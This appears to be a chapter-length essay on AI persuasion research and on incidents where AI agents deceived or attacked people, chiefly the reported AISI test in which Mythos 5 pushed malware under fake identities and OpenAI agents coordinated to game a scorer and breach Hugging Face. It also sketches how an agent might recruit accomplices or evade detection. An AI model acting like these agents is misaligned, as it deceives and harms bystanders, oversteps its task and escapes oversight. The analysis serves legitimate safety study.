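*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the research and employs several of the researchers. In three of the four experiments, each listener first rated a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. The listener then exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

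The AI persuaders were commercial models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts. Their strongest human rivals were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and the AIs talked to separate listeners and never debated each other.

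| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

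The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If the comparison group averaged 50 at the end, people who had talked to a debater would average about 58, and people who had talked to the AI about 63. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

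Slowing the AI down did close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (−1.7 to 1.6). The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. So the AI in this trial was about as good a debater as the champions but could write much faster, which is close to what Aaronson imagined with his accelerated Einstein.

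That advantage may not carry over to a phone call or a meeting, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. Canvassers usually work face to face, so having to type probably also put them at a disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that all their persuaders were strangers to the listeners. The claim that AI beats experts in one conversation is well supported for typed conversations with willing strangers, but it hasn't been tested in other settings.

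### What makes it persuasive, and what happens to accuracy

An earlier and larger set of experiments had suggested that AI's persuasive power comes from facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1). Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

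Giving a model someone's opinions, or training it on personal details as well, made it only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the common fear that an AI could study a person's profile and find an argument they can't resist. But they come from short political exchanges, and an assistant that had talked to someone every day for a year would know much more about them.

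The 2025 experiments are less reassuring about who can build a persuasive AI. The researchers took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most promising of at least twelve replies at every turn. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many open-weight models of that size can run on a laptop, so no developer can withdraw this ability.

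The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that chatbots' facts were especially unreliable when they supported right-wing positions.

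However, lying does not seem to make a model more persuasive. One model that was told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. An indifferent agent would gain little by lying on purpose in such a conversation, but it would also have no reason to check its claims.

### How long the effect lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the 2025 experiments still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The models changed voters' preferences more than television-style adverts usually do, and roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

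Another effect faded much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think, and most of the extra warmth they felt towards Republicans was gone within a week.

The fading of persuasive effects protects public opinion more than it protects a single decision. A campaign that needs votes on Thursday can talk to people on Wednesday, and a fraudster needs a victim to stay convinced only until the transfer clears. Copies of the AI could also return every week to renew the effect if people kept answering, though none of these trials tested that.

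### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment of the expert trial, eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise real money for Save the Children. The firm had collected £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 17.2p (11.3p to 23.1p), and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.4p (0p to 12.8p). More people gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated more.

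This is the basis for the claim that AI is nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers. The true ratio could be quite different, because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain. The AI's lead of 10.8p (6.4p to 15.1p) is more certain.

The sums are also tiny. The listeners earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their attention cost £2 and produced an extra 17p for the charity. The same firm had raised an average of about £36 per donor on the street. A £1 test leaves out much of a canvasser's skill, such as getting a passer-by to stop.

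Petition experiments are more relevant to whether an AI could recruit helpers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another, which is about one extra signature for every five people.

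Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective of eight methods at getting signatures, although it still increased them. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An agent looking for helpers would apparently do better to find sympathisers and encourage them to act than to convert opponents.

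### Enough speakers, too few listeners

In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside argued that AI might persuade on a large scale because it doesn't tire, each conversation can cost less than a human one, and it has no reputation to protect. An AI is also easy to copy, so it could hold many conversations at once. The 2025 experiments involved more than 91,000 conversations over about five months. No published trial has run millions at the same time, but an agent would mainly need compute to do so.

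The AI would also need millions of people to reply to it. Everyone who talked to an AI in the British trials had agreed to do so for pay. In all three of their papers, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would otherwise sit through such long exchanges. Messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so an agent with a brilliant argument and no audience would persuade fewer people than an agent with a mediocre argument and a television channel. Platforms can also demand proof of identity before letting anyone send messages in bulk.

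Knowing that the speaker is an AI offers less protection. Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Rival messages should be a stronger limit on persuasion. The models in the election experiments could argue for either candidate, so an opposing campaign could use the same tool. Listeners in the expert trial heard only one side, which is common in fraud but rare in elections. But if both campaigns rented the same model, its developer could influence the election by deciding which positions the model would argue for. Copies of a model with a hidden goal could also influence it, without the developer's knowledge, by arguing slightly worse for the candidate whose loss would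 serve that goal.

An AI that people already use has little trouble finding listeners. An AI assistant in an office has its colleagues' attention for hours a day without sending unsolicited messages. Those colleagues may include the people who check its work.

### Truth Terminal: money from an investor

In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot he had been chatting with. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had adapted an open-weight model to post crude jokes and philosophical musings on X under that name. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot had messaged Andreessen about its plan to launch a crypto token, and he replied that its terms were acceptable.

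That autumn, someone else created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus. The Information reported that the bot began promoting it without prompting from Ayrey. In ChainCatcher's podcast transcript *a16z Talks GOAT*, Andreessen says the coin went from almost nothing to $300 million in four days and credits the bot's marketing.

This is much weaker evidence of an AI raising money by itself than it sounds. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the bot autonomous. But according to ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, Ayrey was reviewing its posts and choosing which to publish at the time of the gift. Andreessen knew he was talking to a machine and seems to have enjoyed it. Nobody could have spent the $300 million, because that figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and the price would have collapsed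 if the holders had all tried to sell. Much of Truth Terminal's appeal was its novelty, so a thousand copies would not each have found a donor like Andreessen.

Still, the bot got a financial product it had not made. An anonymous developer created the coin and speculators bought it, presumably because they all hoped to profit. An agent with a large audience may not have to persuade helpers one by one if people can make money by associating with it.

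### The users who fought for GPT-4o

Some people have also campaigned to keep an AI model running. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after complaints from paying users. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users protested on X and Reddit under the hashtag #Keep4o, although OpenAI said only 0.1% of daily users still chose the model. One petition collected more than 22,000 signatures, according to RazomUA's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

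In an analysis published on a campaign website, a doctoral candidate at the University of Saskatchewan and Xu (2026) found that the most common reason for keeping the model was a trusted relationship with it, which appeared in 36% of the posts. Campaigners wrote those posts, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary users.

There is no sign that GPT-4o asked for any of this or had any goal of staying in use; the users acted because they liked it. But an indifferent agent with the goal of avoiding shutdown would benefit from the same affection, and could earn it just by being pleasant. The protests worked in 2025 and failed in 2026, so public pressure can delay a model's shutdown without necessarily preventing it. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) also asked OpenAI to release the model openly, which would have left the company permanently unable to shut it down.

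### Asking for a crime

No trial has measured whether an AI can talk people into a serious crime, and it's hard to see how anyone could run one ethically. The closest evidence concerns acts that are cheap, legal and respectable, such as giving 17p to Save the Children, which carries no risk. Someone who agrees to move stolen money risks prison, and so has a strong reason to stop and ask questions first.

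The results so far do not support the idea that AI can talk anyone into anything. Even the hypothetical system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opponents by about a quarter of the scale on average. In the more successful petition experiment, four out of five people either refused to sign or would have signed without the AI.

But we can learn little from an average about the few people who are easiest to persuade, and an agent recruiting accomplices needs only a few. Suppose one person in 100,000 would knowingly help with a crime, and one in 1,000 would report the request. A million conversations would then produce ten helpers and a thousand reports. An agent with many false names might survive that many reports, though a human gang could not, but a thousand similar complaints would give a platform or the police a pattern to look for.

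A careful agent would therefore avoid asking anyone to commit a crime. It could offer an ordinary wage for a task that looks harmless, such as collecting a parcel or renting a room, or it could deceive one chosen person, for instance into accepting its code into a software project. Both approaches only require the person to believe that the request is normal, so the agent wouldn't need to out-argue a debate champion. Someone who refuses an ordinary errand is also unlikely to call the police.

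## Fake identities and a real maintainer: the UK test of July 2026

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to deceive a stranger into accepting its code into a software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes what happened.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into a network and find a protected piece of data called the flag. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It ran seven models a total of 122 times.

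Most runs went as intended, but between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the scope their operators set) against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took almost all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of its runs were involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
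|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the runs were independent, a gap this wide between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. But they weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left on the internet. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the 21% is not the rate of attacks that serious.

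### How the agent tried to get its code accepted

After failing to find the flag by the permitted routes, this agent searched for another way in on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. It found an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and wrongly concluded that the project was connected to the simulated network. The project's real owners had nothing to do with the test.

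Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent hid malicious code in a proposed change and described the change as ready to accept. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach the people who use it. Russian spies got into American government networks this way in 2020.

The agent then researched the project's maintainers and wrote to both of them under invented names, according to the programmer Willison's (2026) description of a diagram from AISI's technical report. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

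Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was the first to expose the attack publicly, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to when he found myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. He saw that a user named miraholt31 had proposed a change containing malware and posted a warning on the project's page.

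The agent replied from the miraholt31 account that the change was harmless. It then created a second account, posing as a German engineer called Lena Brandt, and used it to claim that she had checked the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, it thanked her for the independent verification. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it wanted the second account's reply to look like it came from an unconnected person.

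Demir told Reuters that these replies made him wonder whether he was accusing somebody unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code, and it confirmed his suspicion. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and refused the change "for security reasons".

During the dispute, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look innocent, got past some of GitHub's restrictions, and considered returning under a new identity. The sequence lasted about 34.5 hours. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that it ended because the agent ran out of time.

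A fake supporter may be especially useful to an agent with no reputation. The trials of AI persuasion tested how far one speaker could change a listener's mind by argument. In this case, the agent's arguments about the code were false and a competent reader could check them, so it added a second apparent expert. A person can do this too, but an AI can write as several people at once without hiring anyone.

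### Who stopped it

AISI credits human review, and the Reuters story shows how much that review depended on luck. Demir had no duty to inspect myNetwork and was there because he needed something for his résumé. He kept arguing when two apparent programmers told him he was wrong, and the maintainer still had to believe him rather than them.

Another part of the attack got further. A member of the public who was suspicious of some of the agent's code ran it in an isolated environment built for dangerous software. According to Willison's description of the diagram, the agent briefly had access to that environment. If the person had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent would have had access to that computer instead.

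AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour the team had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But the first unsanctioned actions had happened three days earlier, and nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

AISI found no real-world harm. It also says that the agents nearly succeeded in several cases, because vigilant people stopped them where no technical barrier would have. A student with no official role did the checking here, unlike the regulators who failed to catch Madoff, who had the evidence but didn't check it. It would be unwise to count on every small project having someone like that student.

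Claude, the chatbot Demir used, came from the same developer as the attacker. Earlier we saw that AI managers supervised their subordinates poorly when they shared a model. But Demir's chatbot hadn't been given the job of finding the flag, and he asked it a direct question about one piece of code. Models with similar training can apparently take opposite sides when people give them different jobs.

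### Did it know the people were real?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An agent told to attack a simulated network has some reason to think that everything it meets, including the people, is part of the exercise.

The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that a smaller model, which Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, at one point stopped summarising and wrote that it would not help with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as evidence that the agent's reasoning was deceptive. It does suggest that the plan looked like deception to the smaller model. But it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 believed its victims were real, because someone who deceives a character in a game also plans a deception.

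Anthropic and AISI each published a further analysis on 23 October. Anthropic used replays, in which researchers repeatedly restart a model from a chosen point in the recorded run, sometimes after editing what it sees, and count how often it takes a given action. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a point just before it. The figure fell to 13% when the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that it might harm real people, according to Infobae.

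The same kind of warning had very little effect once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the agent treated its plan as approved in its progress notes and discounted later signs that it was hurting someone.

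The replays start at a point in a run already known to have gone wrong, whereas most of the 43 original runs had no unsanctioned action. The 83% therefore does not estimate how often Mythos 5 attacks people. The difference between 83% and 13% is more useful, because it suggests that the agent gave some weight to real people's interests when reminded of them early enough.

AISI's analysis is harsher. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 kept trying to attack after AISI repeatedly told it that its targets were real people who were not part of the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often said yes and continued anyway. In its reasoning, it frequently justified the attack by treating real targets as simulated. In Anthropic's replays, too, it described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation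 while describing other users in the same conversation as real.

So the most charitable explanation, that the agent honestly thought it was in a fiction, accounts for only part of the evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the behavior to "motivated reasoning", a willingness to take harmful actions, and failures of operational security. An agent's good intentions do little to protect people if it can believe they are imaginary whenever their being real would get in its way.

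### How much was the test to blame?

AISI accepts part of the responsibility because its instructions were wrong in some runs. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), those instructions prohibited the intended route to the flag, which made the exercise very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But in some other runs, agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly and still took unsanctioned actions.

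The agents also had no specific instruction to leave the public internet alone or to avoid social engineering. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

Willison called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" when a tester switches off the filters and gives a hacking agent an open connection. He has a point about the hacking, since the filters are there to stop a model from helping with attacks, and AISI had removed them to watch it attack. But a human expert hired for the same exercise, with the same connection and no filters, would hardly have invented a German engineer to bully a stranger. The disabled filters explain why nothing stopped Mythos 5 from writing malware, but not why it was willing to use it on people outside the exercise.

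The developers of both models release filtered versions to the public, and AISI stresses that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. Kumari reports that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved organisations. These limits lower the present danger to the public, as long as nobody steals the model or releases a comparable one with open weights.

The problem does not seem to be confined to one model, although its frequency varies a great deal. Three other models that Anthropic put through the same replays began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, and Constantin says the newer ones did this much less often than Mythos 5. All three were continuing a record that another model had written, which may have affected the results. But newer models are not necessarily safer. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain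 attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Both October analyses came from organisations with their own work to defend, since AISI designed the test and Anthropic trained the model. Both organisations criticised themselves, and Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", but an outside review would still be useful. AISI said in August that it intended to work on an independent review with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic said it was planning the same. AISI's blog listed no such review on 25 November. An agreement between Anthropic and METR covers four incidents from Anthropic's own cyber evaluations, but not this one.

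### The XZ Utils backdoor

People had already used invented supporters against a maintainer, with much more success. XZ Utils is a small data compression program included in most Linux systems, and Linux runs a large share of the world's servers. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained XZ Utils for years in his spare time without pay.

In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful changes. In 2022, other accounts that nobody had heard of complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and urged him to let someone else help. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the program was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more authority over the project. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to take control of machines that ran it.

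The altered version had reached test editions of several Linux systems when Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached most of the stable editions that companies use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The same attacker seems to have invented the complaining accounts, but this is inferred from how the accounts behaved.

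If Freund had ignored the delay, the attacker might have gained access to an enormous number of servers, which would have been harm at the third level. The attacker took more than two years to get that close, and most of the work was writing good code and waiting, along with putting some pressure on a tired maintainer.

The Mythos 5 agent was crude by comparison. It used new accounts with no history, demanded trust within hours, and aimed at a project that could not have helped it. Maintainers still have reason to worry about such agents, because copying makes the patient approach easier to use on many projects at once. A human attacker who spends two years winning over one maintainer has little time for the next, while an AI operator could assign a copy to each of a thousand small projects. The copies could contribute genuinely useful code until one of the maintainers needed a rest.

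It is unclear whether present agents could keep this up. The longest sequence in the AISI incident lasted a day and a half, and the agent that managed a real shop in San Francisco lost track of its attendance policy. A fake programmer who forgot last year's conversations would look strange, though keeping good records would help prevent this. If all thousand copies made the same recognisable mistake, it would also expose them all together.

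Maintainers could demand proof of identity or a long record before considering anyone's code. Jia Tan would have met the requirement for a long record. Requiring proof of identity would stop many false identities, but it would also discourage newcomers such as Demir.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh outside any laboratory. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the popular charting program matplotlib, describes this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had offered a change meant to make the program faster. Shambaugh refused it because the project requires a human contributor who understands the code and takes responsibility for it.

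The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post about him by name. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI and of guarding his territory, and invented motives for the refusal. It later posted an apology. Afterwards, an anonymous person who claimed to run the agent told Shambaugh that they had not instructed it to write the attack. That is hard to verify, and the person had good reason to play down their part.

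This agent was open about being an AI, its code appears to have been harmless, and its post did not change Shambaugh's decision. In those respects the case is much milder than AISI's. It matters because AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, yet this agent had targeted a real maintainer during ordinary use, apparently without instructions, months before the UK test. An employer or a stranger searching for Shambaugh's name could still find the accusations.

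The three attackers dealt with a maintainer's power to refuse in different ways. Jia Tan gained the maintainer's trust until the maintainer shared that power, Mythos 5 invented a colleague to outvote the critic, and MJ Rathbun tried to make refusing unpleasant. All three methods depend on many maintainers being volunteers who work alone, and only Jia Tan's required much patience.

### A hard task and no harmful goal

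AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task, and that the deception was a by-product. Anthropic likewise found no sign that Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal of its own. It tried to get the flag because AISI had asked for it. In this run it behaved like an indifferent agent, even though its developer had trained it to care about people.

The agent had no malicious goal, so checking for one beforehand would not have prevented the attack. Giving the agent a clear limit at the start might have prevented it, judging by the fall from 83% to 13%, and so might giving it a task it could solve. AISI now checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, requires a reason before it grants internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It is also searching about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

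The threat of punishment was unlikely to deter the agent, because its run would end within days however it behaved. The agent was also hard to catch. Demir thought he had exposed a human hacker until AISI wrote to tell him otherwise. GitHub could suspend the false accounts, but it was AISI that linked them to a particular model, because it had the records and chose to publish. A criminal running the same agent would not have written to Demir or published the findings.

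The lack of a harmful goal did limit the damage in one way. An agent whose only goal is to capture a flag has no further use for its victims afterward, and no reason to infect more machines than it needs. A malicious agent would have picked a program with millions of users instead of a small network scanner, and would have kept using the machines it compromised. It would also have had good reason to wait, as Jia Tan did.

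But an indifferent agent can harm people needlessly if it is mistaken about what will help. The myNetwork project had no connection to the exercise, so if its maintainer had given in, the agent would have put malware on strangers' computers without getting any closer to the flag. AISI had specialists who discovered that some of its instructions were wrong. A business that gives an agent internet access and an impossible job will see that the agent kept trying, but may never find out that the job was impossible.

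## Agents acting together: the attack on Hugging Face

In the UK test, Mythos 5 had to invent its supporters. Two weeks earlier, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves.

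### An exam with impossible questions

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a hidden flag. Some of the exercises (30 to 40%, ExploitGym's makers estimate) are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reports that no model has ever solved 198 of 898 exercises (22%).

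On 7 and 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, with its filters against hacking switched off. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But agents given impossible exercises began looking for other ways to pass, and noticed traces of each other in a shared service that supplied their software. Late on 8 July, one of them used the service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents were using it as a message board and had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the exercises they discussed, 93% were among the 22% that no model had solved.

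Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail them if they had obtained the flag improperly. They spent the next few days trying to get past this check, although as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI did not run one.

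### How one agent came to coordinate

About ten hours after the first request for help, a new agent found the board. It had the same exercise as the agent that had started the board, but far more computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent saw that many agents were repeating each other's work ("We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts") and began assigning jobs.

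Nobody had appointed the coordinator, but it had the founder's notes and more time than most agents, and others did what it asked. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point worked on something that began with the coordinator. It organised a lot of work, but it did not control the group, since most assignments came from other agents and most of the sampled agents had never worked on anything it started.

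The coordinator divided the work into three main projects: making the impossible exercises solvable, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring. Other agents built shared tools or studied why their machines sometimes restarted. They also made rules that let an agent claim ownership of a piece of shared equipment and let others post a "hold" or a "veto" on a risky action.

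These rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped answering, a teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto its plan before going ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

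Unlike the vending agents, the ExploitGym agents were not rivals, and one good trick would help them all.

### Agents that risked their own exercises

Some of the experiments could crash the program an agent was supposed to attack, or end the agent's run. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent told it to keep its promise, arguing that it had no chance of a good score anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

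The recruiters' argument made sense to agents that had seen a flag obtained by the shortcut, because they believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Their V in the deterrence formula from the paperclip case was close to zero. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to give it up, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own experiment minutes before submitting its answer. It had estimated the risk to its score at more than 10%, and thought the experiment could help only if its existing flag was wrong, which it considered unlikely.

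Self-interest doesn't explain all of this behavior, because agents also shared discoveries that could not help them and called this altruistic. Their training may explain the sharing. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and its later review found that some had also learned to use improvised channels, which the training then reinforced. This explanation seems more likely than loyalty to other AIs, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it.

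The habit, wherever it came from, weakens one reason to think that copies with a shared goal would struggle to act together. OpenAI had given these agents separate exercises and no approved way to contact each other. They found an unapproved one, and most trusted each other almost immediately.

### Why they joined the attack

On 9 July, the board's founder noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar exercises, and asked whether anyone could get access. The next day, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read private files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in, and about 700 agents took part in all.

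Several other agents took the lead in assigning jobs during the attack. The original coordinator sent agents to check whether Hugging Face's servers were connected to its own exercise, and lost interest when they found no connection.

The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one. Of the 100, 97 joined for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60%.

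IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators had thought the agents wanted the answers. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, while Wijk and colleagues could also read their reasoning. There is therefore better evidence that the agents wanted the scorer, though there was no time to check the classifications in detail.

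The agents often said the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. It had worked out that another agent was probably behind some harmful uploads to Hugging Face and concluded, in the report's paraphrase, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." Another agent decided not to restart or delete the company's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but went on using stolen credentials.

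Agents on the board could also restrain one another. One that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it could write to a researcher to request data. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Two weeks later, Mythos 5, which had no other agents to ask, wrote to strangers under false names. But this was one veto among tens of thousands of messages, and "peers doing it" was also a reason to carry on.

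No agent warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. If 700 people took part in a crime for a weekend, at least one of them would probably call the police.

### The damage and who noticed

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, some of them on other services that the agents passed through first. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days.

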